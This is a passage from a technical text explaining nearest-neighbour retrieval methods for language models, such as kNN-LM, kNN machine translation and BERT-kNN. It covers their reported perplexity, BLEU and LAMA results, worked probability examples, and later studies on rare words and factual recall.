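| Stored context | Next word | Squared distance | exp(−d) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your package will arrive on | Friday | 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| The courier should reach you on | Monday | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 |
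| We deliver to your street on | Friday | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

Friday gets 0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76 of the vote. If the model alone gives Friday a probability of 0.10 and λ is 0.25, the mixture gives it

0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.10 ≈ 0.26

The neighbours contribute about 0.19 to Friday's probability, nearly three quarters of the total, even though their weight in the mixture is only a quarter.

The mixture also limits the damage that bad neighbours can do. In the worst case, none of them has the right word, and its probability falls to 75% of what the model gave it. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.03 and every neighbour has it, the probability rises to 0.27, nine times as much. Perplexity depends on the product of the probabilities, so one such gain makes up for seven worst-case losses. A datastore can therefore lower the perplexity of a text while making most of its words less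 likely.

### What the datastore did to perplexity

The main experiments used a model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. Adding a datastore built from the same articles lowered the model's perplexity on new articles from 18.65 to 16.12. This is surprising because the model had already been trained on all the text in the datastore.

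The paper's abstract reports a lower perplexity, 15.79, but that result also uses a separate cache that searches for similar contexts earlier in the test document. The cache alone reduced perplexity only from 18.65 to 18.27.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tried datastores with text that the model hadn't seen. They trained models of the same size on other collections and measured perplexity on held-out text:

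| Training text | Datastore | Test text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | none | Wikipedia | 19.59 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | none | Wikipedia | 15.17 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | none | Books | 34.84 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 20.47 |
| Books | none | Books | 11.89 |
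| Books | Books | Books | 10.89 |

Storing the 3 billion tokens worked better than training on them. Storing about half of them, 1.6 billion, was enough to outperform the model trained on all of them. But both models had 247 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. The result may not hold for larger models, which might have learned more from the additional text.

The results on books are more mixed. Adding a datastore of books to the Wikipedia model lowered its perplexity by 14 points, which is useful if training a new model is too expensive. A model trained on books still did far better, probably because both its vectors and its predictions suited the material.

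### Layer, number of neighbours and interpolation weight

A language model computes many vectors for each context, and the datastore needs only one. This model has 16 layers, each consisting of attention and a *feed-forward network*, which processes each position separately. Khandelwal and colleagues compared vectors from different points in the last layer. Without a datastore, perplexity on the validation text was 17.96, and with one it was:

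| Vector stored | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Input to attention | 16.76 |
| Input to the feed-forward network | 16.06 |
| Output of the layer | 17.01 |

All the vectors in this table have been rescaled. Without rescaling, the best option scored 17.06. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that attention contributes more to representing the context, while the feed-forward network mainly helps predict the next word. If so, the output makes a poorer search vector because it reflects the prediction more and the context less.

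Perplexity kept falling as *k* rose to 1,024. However, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, got much of the improvement from the same model with far fewer neighbours:

| Neighbours | Best λ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 17.10 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 16.66 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 16.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 16.06 |

One neighbour provides 45% of the full gain, and eight, still few enough to read, provide 68%.

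The best λ depends on how much the datastore adds to what the model learned in training. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103, where the datastore repeated the training text, and 0.65 worked best when they applied a model trained on Wikipedia to books. The best value also rose as the datastore grew.

### Reading the retrieved contexts

One test article is about a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s. At one point it reads "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model gave this word a probability of 0.124 and the neighbours gave it 0.998. Khandelwal and colleagues print four of the retrieved contexts, which end as follows:

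| End of stored context | Next word | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Warbrick had a lasting impact on the | development | 0.998 |
| Glebe immediately made a big impact on the | district | 0.00012 |
| his impact on the | game | 0.000034 |
| The series has had a significant impact on the | development | 0.00000092 |

All four end in "impact on the", but only the first is about the same team, which Joseph Warbrick captained. It is so much closer than the others that it gets nearly all the weight in the vote. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives "development" a probability of 0.34, and this one sentence contributes 0.25 to that total. A reader can find out why the probability rose by reading that sentence alone.

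A second example shows what retrieved contexts can leave out. In a singer's biography, the words "as Micaela in Bizet's" are followed by "Carmen". The neighbours gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624, and the model gave it 0.167. The three contexts printed in the paper all end in "Bizet's", and two of them continue with "Carmen". They show that Carmen is an opera by Bizet, but none mentions that Micaela is a character in it. Khandelwal and colleagues chose these examples from cases where the neighbours did much better than the model, so they show the method at its best.

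It is unclear how many contexts a reader would need in general. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that, with GPT-2 Large, the top word gets 93% of the neighbours' vote on average, and typically only two or three words get any votes. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) also used a GPT-2 model, but found that an average of 251 words got some share of the vote and that 22 words made up 80% of it. A difference in temperature could explain the discrepancy.

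*TokenShapley* (2025) uses a datastore of this kind to attribute single words in a model's answer to parts of the text the model was given. These attributions, like neighbours displayed beside a trained classifier, don't necessarily show how the model produced its output.

### Memorising the text in the weights

The datastore held only text the model had already seen, so a model that knew this text by heart might do equally well without it. To test this, Khandelwal and colleagues trained the same network without *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and normally discourages memorising. Its training error fell to zero, so it could predict every word of the training text correctly.

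The memorising model was much worse on new text, with a validation perplexity of 28.59 against 17.96 for the ordinary model. Mixing the two models' predictions lowered perplexity by only 0.1 points, while adding the datastore to the ordinary model lowered it by 1.9. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) repeated the test with another model, and perplexity fell even less, from 21.75 to 21.73.

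Khandelwal and colleagues conjecture that when a network memorises its training text in its weights, its vectors capture the similarity between contexts less well. The network can learn to continue each training sentence without placing similar contexts close together, so its knowledge doesn't carry over to new sentences. A datastore avoids this because it records the text without changing the network that produces the vectors.

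The benefit also doesn't come just from matching short phrases. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed the language model with one that counts which words follow which short sequences, perplexity improved by only about 0.2 points. Such a model can match "impact on the", but it can't identify which of the matching passages is about the same rugby team.

### Storage and speed

The datastore for WikiText-103 holds 103 million vectors of 1,024 numbers each. At 4 bytes per number, this comes to

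103,000,000 × 1,024 × 4 ≈ 422 billion bytes

or about 420 gigabytes, nearly 14,000 times the size of the bank's memory. A datastore of 3 billion tokens would take up about 12 terabytes.

Khandelwal and colleagues therefore compressed each vector to 64 bytes for the search, which reduces the 420 gigabytes to less than 7. Predictions were worse when they calculated the votes from the compressed vectors, with a validation perplexity of 16.5, compared with 16.06 when they used the full vectors of the neighbours they had found.

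Building the search index took about two hours on one ordinary processor. Processing the validation text of about 250,000 words took 25 minutes, or 6 milliseconds per word. That is fast enough for an experiment, but a program that writes long texts would have to repeat the search for every word.

Each stored pair also contains only a vector and one word, with no readable context. Anyone who wants to inspect the neighbours has to keep the original text and each vector's position in it.

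### Nearest-neighbour translation

Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, extended the method to translation. A translation model also writes one word at a time, but it predicts each word from the whole sentence in the original language and the translation so far. Each datastore entry pairs a vector for this context with the next word of a human translation. The neighbours' vote also has an adjustable temperature.

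They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human one. A strong German–English model improved from 37.59 to 39.08 with a datastore of 770 million tokens from its own training data. A multilingual model gained an average of 1.4 points across 17 language pairs.

The gains were much larger on specialised texts, as long as the datastore contained texts of the same kind:

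| German–English texts | Model alone | With general datastore, 770 million tokens | With specialised datastore | Size of specialised datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 45.7 | 46.7 | 61.8 | 18.3 million |
| Medicine | 39.9 | 40.2 | 54.4 | 5.7 million |
| Computing | 38.0 | 40.3 | 45.8 | 3.1 million |
| Koran | 16.3 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 450,000 |
| Film subtitles | 29.2 | 29.2 | 31.7 | 159 million |

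The specialised datastores raised the average by 8.8 points, and a single datastore of all the texts raised it by 9.2. For law and medicine the best λ was 0.8, so the neighbours supplied most of the prediction. A hospital could in principle adapt a general translation model by storing its own past translations, and could later remove a translation by deleting its rows.

Translation needed different settings from next-word prediction. Retrieving more than 64 neighbours didn't improve translations and sometimes made them worse. A temperature of 10 or 100 worked best. A temperature of 1 gave clearly worse translations because it put nearly all the weight on a single neighbour.

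Khandelwal and colleagues call the method easily interpretable, and some of their examples support this. In one, the next English word was "military", and all eight neighbours had the same word. Three of the four contexts they print are about control over the armed forces, in settings as different as Turkey under Erdoğan and Japan in 1932. These contexts show a reader which phrase the word depends on.

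Another example is harder to interpret because the correct name appears nowhere in the datastore. The model had to write the name Haysom, which it splits into "Hay" and "som". The neighbours for the first piece included Hayes and Haydn, and those for the second included Grissom and Folsom. The vote produced the right name, but a reader could inspect every neighbour without seeing it.

Searching billions of entries for every word made translation about a hundred times slower. *Fast Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2021) narrows the search. For each word in the sentence being translated, the method finds the most similar occurrences of the same word in the stored sentences, then searches only the translations of those occurrences. The original approach remains in use, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists better translations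 without retraining among the approach's advantages.

### Why stored training text helps

The gain on WikiText-103 needs explaining because the model had already trained on everything in the datastore. Xu and colleagues observe that a language model's last step is already something like a vote. It compares the context vector with one learned vector for each word in the vocabulary and turns the similarities into probabilities. The datastore lookup does the same with about 5,000 vectors per word, using a context vector from before the last feed-forward network instead of after it.

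They separated these differences by making other additions to a model of 268 million parameters:

| Addition to the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 21.75 |
| Full datastore | 19.10 |
| One learned vector per word, compared with the earlier context vector | 20.35 |
| A second model, trained from a different random start | 18.94 |

The method in the third row uses no stored examples, yet it achieves more than half of the datastore's gain. A large part of the improvement therefore comes from combining predictions based on two different vectors for the same context. Learning more vectors per word, up to nine, brought no consistent further gain, although larger datastores kept helping.

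In the last row, averaging two ordinary models did slightly better than adding a datastore of about 300 gigabytes, so a fall in perplexity doesn't show that the model has made good use of particular stored texts. But the benefits of averaging and of the datastore are at least partly separate, since three models with a datastore did better than four without one.

Approximate search also lowered perplexity, from 19.74 with exact neighbours and distances to 19.17 with approximate ones. Xu and colleagues think the inexactness stops the vote from relying too heavily on text that the model has already learned. A better temperature removes most of this difference, and exact distances then work better on the full datastore, as Khandelwal and colleagues had found. Missing some of the true neighbours still gives a small advantage. In the bank's memory, a missed neighbour is an error, because a clerk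 reads the list of neighbours as the reason for the label.

Xu and colleagues also tried GPT-2 models with 82 to 774 million parameters and found that larger models gained less.

### When the neighbours are close copies

Among the examples that Khandelwal and colleagues print is a test sentence about Anzac Day, the day on which Australians and New Zealanders remember the Gallipoli campaign. Its nearest neighbour is nearly the same sentence from another article. Drozdov and colleagues tested how much of the gain depends on overlaps like this. They removed from the datastore every passage that shared a run of eight or more words with the test text, together with the words around it:

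| Test text | Model alone | Full datastore | Overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

On Wikipedia, three quarters of the gain disappeared. Wikipedia contains a lot of repeated text, and retrieving it accounted for much of what looked like generalisation. On books, 85% of the gain remained, which means close copies can't be the whole explanation.

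The book examples illustrate the remaining matches. One sentence describes theatres "thronged from pit to gallery". Its nearest neighbour describes a theatre crowded "from pit to dome", and the sixth nearest describes a storm of feeling sweeping "from stall to gallery". These contexts share a turn of phrase, which is enough to suggest the next word.

The neighbours helped most when the nearest one was very close. Drozdov and colleagues used this to choose λ separately for each prediction. They sorted the validation contexts by the distance of the nearest neighbour, divided them into 32 equal groups, and found the best λ for each group. On WikiText-103 this reduced perplexity from 16.12 to 15.50, better than the 15.79 that Khandelwal and colleagues reached with a cache. On books perplexity fell only slightly, from 43.93 to 43.58.

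Forming the groups by counting shared words instead of comparing vectors worked almost as well, at 15.54. Both versions apply the same principle as the bank's distance threshold, that a vote among distant neighbours should have less influence.

### Does a datastore help with rare words?

Khandelwal and colleagues found that the cases where neighbours helped most typically contained rare patterns, such as facts, names and near-copies of training sentences, and concluded that a datastore is particularly useful for these. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, dispute this for rare words.

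They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a datastore of Wikipedia articles, which its developers had left out of its training data. On the standard test articles, perplexity fell from 14.37 to 10.74. They then divided WikiText-103 differently, so that the test articles contained more rare words, and the fall was smaller, from 17.30 to 15.68. For words that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours on average gave the right word a lower probability than the model did. Some examples are:

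| Right word | Occurrences in datastore | Average probability, neighbours | Average probability, model | How often the search found the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

The search often fails to find a rare word even among 1,024 neighbours, so the word gets no votes. Nishida and colleagues give two further reasons. First, the contexts of rare words are scattered among those of other words. If a word occurs fewer than ten times, the nearest neighbour of its stored context usually belongs to a different word. Second, compression distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of common words, although the correlation between this distortion and the datastore's effect on predictions was only −0.20.

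These averages don't show whether the datastore makes perplexity worse on rare words. Suppose a rare word occurs twice. The first time, the model gives it a probability of 0.80 and the neighbours give it 0. The second time, the model gives it 0.01 and the neighbours give it 0.60. The neighbours' average is lower, at 0.30 against about 0.41. But with λ at 0.25, the mixture gives the word 0.60 and then 0.16, and perplexity over the two occurrences falls from 11.2 to 3.3. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their averages and perplexity aren't identical, but they expect similar trends. The trends could easily differ for rare words, because the model may be nearly certain of a word in one place and give it almost no probability in another.

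Drozdov and colleagues, who did measure perplexity, found that the datastore helped most with the kinds of word the model predicted worst, including proper nouns, which are often rare. The largest improvement they mention is 16.3%, for adjectives. Their model had trained on the stored text and GPT-2 XL had not, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

The dispute also involves a confusion between rare words and rare contexts. In the rugby example, "development" is a common word, but the subject of the text before it was unusual. Nishida and colleagues also examined rare contexts, by counting how often the preceding few tokens occurred in the datastore, and found no special benefit for rare sequences. But "impact on the" is a common phrase, so this count would not show that the rugby context was rare.

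Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested grammar instead. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which of the two got the higher probability. One of their models was again GPT-2 XL. With a datastore and 16 neighbours, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Grammar tested | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
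| Agreement of subject and verb | 96% to 95% | 71% to 83% |
| Questions with words like "who" | 93% to 93% | 69% to 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89% to 95% | 41% to 70% |

A much smaller model, trained on 50 million words from sources suited to children, showed the same pattern. The datastore narrowed the gap between common and rare words but never closed it. Liu and Kim chose these settings partly because they gave general gains on sentences with rare words, so the figures probably make the datastore look somewhat more effective than it is.

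Their result is compatible with that of Nishida and colleagues. Judging whether "the herons sleeps" is grammatical requires knowing which verb form follows a plural noun, not predicting "herons". Sentences about other birds or about buses can show which form is correct. Liu and Kim found that neighbours with the same sentence structure helped most, while neighbours chosen only for similar meaning mostly brought no benefit or lowered accuracy. So a datastore may do little to help predict rare words and still help with the grammar around them.

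### Replacing the datastore with a network

MLP Memory, the method of Wei and colleagues, keeps a separate memory but replaces the stored examples with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network made only of feed-forward layers. The MLP takes the language model's context vector and learns to output the probabilities that a vote among neighbours would have produced.

Training it still requires a datastore. For each context in the collection, Wei and colleagues searched for neighbours, leaving out the context itself, and saved the result of the vote. They then trained the network to minimise

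α · KL(p_neighbours ‖ p_network) − (1 − α) · ln p_network(y)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the neighbours'. The second penalises the network for giving a low probability to the word y that came next. They found that α = 0.4 worked best, so using both terms worked better than copying the neighbours alone. After training, they discard the datastore and mix the network's output with the language model's, using λ as before.

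For 5 billion tokens, a datastore for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 40 terabytes, while the network that compresses this memory takes up 4 gigabytes. The network produced the first word of an answer 5.6 times faster than kNN-LM did, and its speed doesn't depend on the size of the collection.

The network also seems to work better than the datastore. Across five sets of questions, Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023, averaged 32.1 alone, 32.6 with a datastore and 36.1 with the network. However, Wei and colleagues tuned λ on each task for the network but fixed it at 0.1 for the datastore, so the tuning may explain part of the difference.

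Weights can thus hold much of what a datastore provides, although the memorising model of Khandelwal and colleagues couldn't. The training target probably explains the difference. Their model learned the one word that followed each context, while this network learns which words followed similar contexts, so similarity is built into what it memorises.

Wei and colleagues give four single-word predictions to show what the network learned. For Bradley, the surname of a US general, the model alone gave a probability of 0.01, the neighbours 0.74 and the network 0.75. For the common word "in", the probabilities were 0.65, 0.01 and 0.44. They take this as a sign that neighbours are good at predicting rare names and poor at predicting common function words. Nishida and colleagues found roughly the opposite on average, and averages over a whole test set are much stronger evidence than four chosen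 examples.

The drawback is that the memory is now in the network's parameters, where nobody can inspect it. With a datastore, a reader who wonders why the model predicted "Bradley" can look for the stored sentence behind it, but the network contains no such sentence. To remove a wrong or private text, the model's owner has to repeat the search for the affected contexts and retrain the network. Wei and colleagues could keep the datastore and print the nearest contexts beside each prediction, but those contexts would no longer contribute directly to the prediction.

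## Recalling facts with a searched memory: Kassner and Schütze's BERT-kNN

In 2020, Kassner and Schütze built BERT-kNN to answer factual questions by adding a datastore of Wikipedia sentences to BERT. The system runs a keyword search before it looks for neighbours, and much of its accuracy seems to depend on that search. The next-word models of Khandelwal and colleagues have no such step.

### Questions with one missing word

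BERT fills in blanks, so one can question it by writing the answer as a sentence with a word missing. "Where was Dante born?" becomes "Dante was born in ___". Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, collected about 51,000 such sentences in a test called LAMA, short for "language model analysis". It has four parts:

| Part | Sentences | Example | Answer |
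|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, births and deaths | 5,527 | Dante was born in ___ | Florence |
| T-REx, 41 kinds of fact | 34,039 | iPod Touch is produced by ___ | Apple |
| ConceptNet, common sense | 11,458 | Ravens can ___ | fly |
| SQuAD, general questions | 305 | The theory of relativity was developed by ___ | Einstein |

For the first two parts, Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern for each kind of fact and inserted the names. Every answer is a single word from BERT's vocabulary. A model scores a point if the word it ranks first is the listed answer. The final score is an average over the kinds of fact, so a kind with few questions counts as much as one with many.

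The larger BERT scored 32.3% on T-REx without any training on the questions, compared with 22.0% for always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might one day replace databases of facts, but warned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together.

### Recall or guesswork

BERT correctly answered that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, but it answered that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, compare BERT to a quiz contestant who gives these two answers. The second answer makes the first look like a guess from the name too.

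To measure the effect, they removed questions with helpful names from the T-REx and Google-RE parts of LAMA. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". Then they asked BERT which language, city or country each person's first name and surname were common in, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. On the remaining questions, called LAMA-UHN for "unhelpful names", the smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

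The kind of question can also be a clue to the answer, as names can. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, wrote new T-REx-style questions in which every answer to a given kind of question was equally common. The larger BERT scored 16.5% on these, compared with 30.4% on the originals. The five answers it gave most often to each kind of question made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common right answers covered only 8% of the questions. Some of the drop may instead be due to rare answers, since an even spread includes more of them and BERT does worse on words it has seen less often.

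When Cao and colleagues tested BERT on where people had worked, it scored 11% with the pattern "x used to work in y" and 40% with "x was born in y". The second pattern is about birthplaces, but it leads BERT to name cities that are common answers in the test.

BERT's recall may resemble a nearest-neighbour search. In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) gave BERT a list of possible answers of the right type, such as countries, and it scored 39.6% on T-REx. They compared it with fastText, which, like GloVe, gives each word one fixed vector. For "Paris is the capital of ___", this method picked the country whose vector was closest to that of "Paris", ignoring the rest of the sentence. It scored 41.2% with a vocabulary of a million entries, but only 26.9% with BERT's own vocabulary. Similar scores also don't prove that the two methods work alike.

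### Building and searching the datastore

Kassner and Schütze built their datastore from a December 2016 copy of English Wikipedia. They replaced each word in each sentence with a blank, one at a time, and ran the sentence through the smaller BERT. They then stored the vector at the blank together with the missing word. They skipped words that BERT splits into several pieces, so the datastore can't supply them as answers.

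This produced 900 million entries, which would take up about 2.8 terabytes uncompressed. Every entry needs its own run of BERT, because the blank is in a different place each time. One of their graphics processors handled 300 entries per second, so a server with eight would need about four days to process them all.

BERT-kNN answers a question in four steps:

1. A keyword search picks up to three Wikipedia articles. It compares words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones. For questions about a named person or thing, it searches for that name, and if the name has its own article it uses only that article.
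2. BERT turns the question into a vector at the blank, as it did for the stored sentences.
3. The program finds the 128 closest entries from the chosen articles. Each votes for its word with weight exp(−d/6), where d is the Euclidean distance.
4. The program mixes the vote with BERT's own prediction, giving the neighbours a weight of 0.3 and BERT a weight of 0.7.

BERT-kNN takes its vectors from the eleventh of BERT's twelve layers. With these, it scored 39.4% on T-REx and Google-RE together, compared with 36.8% using the twelfth layer and 34.7% using the tenth. kNN-LM also worked better with vectors taken from before the final output.

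### Where was Hans Gefors born?

Hans Gefors is a Swedish composer, and the question is "Hans Gefors was born in ___". BERT's three likeliest answers are Oslo, Copenhagen and Bergen. These are all Scandinavian cities, so BERT has the right kind of answer but the wrong city. The neighbours give Stockholm practically the whole vote. The mixture is then:

| Answer | Neighbours | BERT | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
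| Stockholm | 1.00 | about 0.09 | 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.09 ≈ 0.36 |
| Oslo | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.3 × 0.00 + 0.7 × 0.22 ≈ 0.15 |
| Copenhagen | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.00 + 0.7 × 0.18 ≈ 0.13 |

Kassner and Schütze don't print BERT's probability for Stockholm, but the total of 0.36 implies roughly 0.09.

BERT's prediction has more than twice the weight of the neighbours', but the neighbours' answer still wins because BERT spreads its probability over many cities. When the neighbours all give the same word, another word can win only if BERT's probability for it exceeds its probability for the neighbours' word by more than 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the right word gets half of the neighbours' vote and the rest is scattered over many words, a lead of 0.21 in BERT's probabilities is enough for a wrong word to win.

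Another of their examples shows how strict the scoring is. For "Tesla was in favour of the ___ current type", "alternating" gets 0.87 of the neighbours' vote and also ranks first in the mixture, but it counts as a mistake because the listed answer is "ac".

### What the neighbours added

The scores on T-REx and Google-RE together, in per cent, were:

| Model | All questions | Without helpful names |
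|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 27.7 | 20.6 |
| BERT, larger | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| E-BERT | 36.2 | 31.1 |
| BERT-kNN | 39.4 | 34.8 |

E-BERT, Poerner and colleagues' own remedy, adds a ready-made vector for each named person or thing to BERT's input. Removing the questions with helpful names lowered the smaller BERT's score by about a quarter, but BERT-kNN's by only about an eighth. One would expect this if the datastore replaced guesses with facts from the articles.

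Without the keyword search, BERT-kNN scored 26.9%, slightly below BERT alone. This is probably because the vector at a blank mainly represents what kind of word belongs there. "Hans Gefors was born in ___" resembles thousands of sentences about other people's births, which don't help to find his birthplace. The keyword search finds the article about Gefors, and the vectors are then needed only to find the sentence in it about his birth.

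The comparison isn't entirely fair. To search all 900 million entries, Kassner and Schütze had to compress the vectors and use approximate search, which may explain some of the loss. For most questions, the keyword search also has information that BERT doesn't, namely which words are the name.

### Where BERT or the neighbours do better alone

The mixture isn't always the best choice:

| Questions | BERT | Neighbours alone | Mixture |
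|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 9.8 | 51.1 | 48.6 |
| T-REx | 29.1 | 34.4 | 38.7 |
| ConceptNet | 15.6 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| SQuAD | 14.1 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Facts from 2020 pages | 18.8 | 21.5 | 27.1 |

The questions in Google-RE are only about where and when people were born and where they died, which a biography usually states in a sentence much like the question. BERT is poor at predicting these facts, especially dates, so mixing in its prediction makes the results worse overall.

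T-REx covers a much wider range. For example, an article may not state a person's native language outright, but BERT can often predict it from the name. The neighbours and BERT therefore tend to fail on different questions, and the mixture beats either alone.

The neighbours do badly on ConceptNet. Kassner and Schütze suggest that this is because Wikipedia seldom states things like "birds can fly", and because a keyword search has trouble finding a relevant article. The scoring also lowers the results since, as *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out, the test accepts only one word to complete a sentence like "birds have ___" when many would be correct.

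For "Ears can ___ sound", the listed answer is "hear", which BERT ranks first, while the neighbours favour "detect". Kassner and Schütze's table gives the mixture as 0.27 for "hear" and 0.23 for "detect", but their formula gives about 0.24 and 0.27. The table appears to have swapped the two, which would mean that adding the neighbours changed the top answer from right to wrong.

On SQuAD, the neighbours alone and the mixture differ by only about two questions out of 305. Kassner and Schütze used these same questions to choose their settings, so both scores are probably a little too high. They also used an equal number of ConceptNet questions to choose the settings, but left those out of the test.

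That choice may explain why the neighbours' weight is too low for Google-RE. Half of the tuning questions came from a source where neighbours help and half from one where they hurt, so 0.3 is a compromise. Kassner and Schütze note that a separate weight for each dataset could improve results.

### Adding facts without retraining

Kassner and Schütze also tested whether BERT-kNN can learn facts that BERT never saw in training, with the results in the last row of the table. They collected 34,637 facts from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, ran the pages through BERT and added the results to the datastore. BERT alone scored 18.8%, and the mixture scored 27.1%.

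BERT alone scored 18.8% without having been trained on these pages, which is another sign of guesswork. Its training data probably contained some of the facts, though, because a new page can be about an old subject.

Adding a fact is easier than changing one. If a footballer moves to another club, the old sentences remain in the datastore and still count as votes for the old club. In *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*, Min, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case with a related model called NPM. They replaced its entire 2019 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2022, which removed the outdated sentences. On facts that had changed, accuracy rose from 2.9% to 17.5%. On facts that hadn't, it stayed about the same, at 18.9% and 19.5%.

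### Differences from kNN-LM

Both systems mix a model's prediction with a vote among stored contexts, but they differ in most of the details:

| | kNN-LM | BERT-kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Word to predict | The next one | A missing one |
| Context | Text before the word | Text on both sides |
| Stored vector | Input to the last feed-forward network | Layer 11, at the blank |
| Entries in the main experiment | 103 million | 900 million |
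| What it searches | The whole datastore | Up to three articles |
| Neighbours | 1,024 | 128 |
| Neighbours' weight | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Measure of success | Perplexity | Share of right answers |
| Time | 6 milliseconds per word | 2 seconds per question |

A left-to-right model produces a usable vector at every position in a single pass over the text, so a kNN-LM datastore takes far less computation per entry than BERT-kNN's. kNN-LM can probably also do without a keyword search because it predicts words in the middle of an article, where the preceding text usually reveals the subject, as in the rugby team example. A LAMA question mentions its subject only once, in a sentence of a few words.

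The measures also score predictions differently. Raising the right word's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers perplexity considerably, but it doesn't improve the LAMA score unless it makes that word the model's top prediction.

Kassner and Schütze left showing users the retrieved sentences as a justification for each answer to future work. These sentences could be more useful than the bank's neighbours, because a sentence from Gefors's own article is evidence about Gefors and not just a similar case. They wouldn't fully explain the mixture, but in this example the neighbours supplied 0.30 of Stockholm's 0.36.

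### Giving the model the passage

A simpler design does without the stored vectors. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, used the same kind of keyword search to find one Wikipedia paragraph and put it in BERT's input with the question. BERT then filled in the blank as usual:

| Questions | Larger BERT | Larger BERT with paragraph | Smaller BERT | BERT-kNN |
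|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 | 48.6 |
| T-REx | 32.3 | 43.1 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 34.3 | 14.1 | 24.9 |

The two systems use different sizes of BERT and allow different sets of answers, so comparing each with its own baseline is fairer. Adding the datastore helped more on Google-RE, adding the paragraph helped more on SQuAD, and the gains were similar on T-REx.

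A retrieved paragraph can sometimes help a model that reads it, even if the answer isn't in the paragraph. On T-REx, adding the paragraph corrected 17.2% of BERT's answers, and in about a fifth of these cases the paragraph didn't contain the answer. It also changed 6.3% of the answers from right to wrong. When Petroni and colleagues supplied a paragraph about the wrong subject, accuracy fell by 0.5 points if they marked where the paragraph ended and the question began, and by 12.4 points if they didn't.

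This design needs only the text and a keyword index, not a vector for every word of Wikipedia. Other systems from 2020 developed the idea further. REALM trained the search and the model together, and others trained models to write an answer from several retrieved passages. By 2022, Min and colleagues were describing retrieval followed by generation as the approach of recent work. The drawback, as when a language model reads the bank's neighbours, is that the retrieved text no longer determines the answer.

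NPM, Min and colleagues' model, drops the language model's own prediction and can fill a blank only with a phrase from its text collection. It produces two vectors for the blank, one to find the start of a suitable phrase and one to find its end, so it can return long or rare names that BERT-kNN has to skip. Training pulled the vectors for the same phrase in different passages closer together.

NPM also kept Kassner and Schütze's keyword step. Without it, accuracy on a version of T-REx that included longer answers fell from 34.5% to 16.1%. So even an encoder trained for this search had trouble finding the right subject by vectors alone, though the version without keywords again relied on approximate search. On the changed facts, NPM scored 17.5%, slightly below the 20.1% of T5, a model that read retrieved passages. On the unchanged facts, NPM scored 19.5% and T5 scored 14.9%.

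### Storing a model's own answers

Kassner's later work stores a model's own statements instead of text written by people. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, asked a question-answering model whether thousands of simple sentences about 85 animals and plants were true. They use "belief" to mean a sentence that the model accepts. The model accepted nearly all the true sentences but also many false ones, such as "A poodle is a bathroom". The memory records each sentence, the model's yes-or-no answer, and its confidence.

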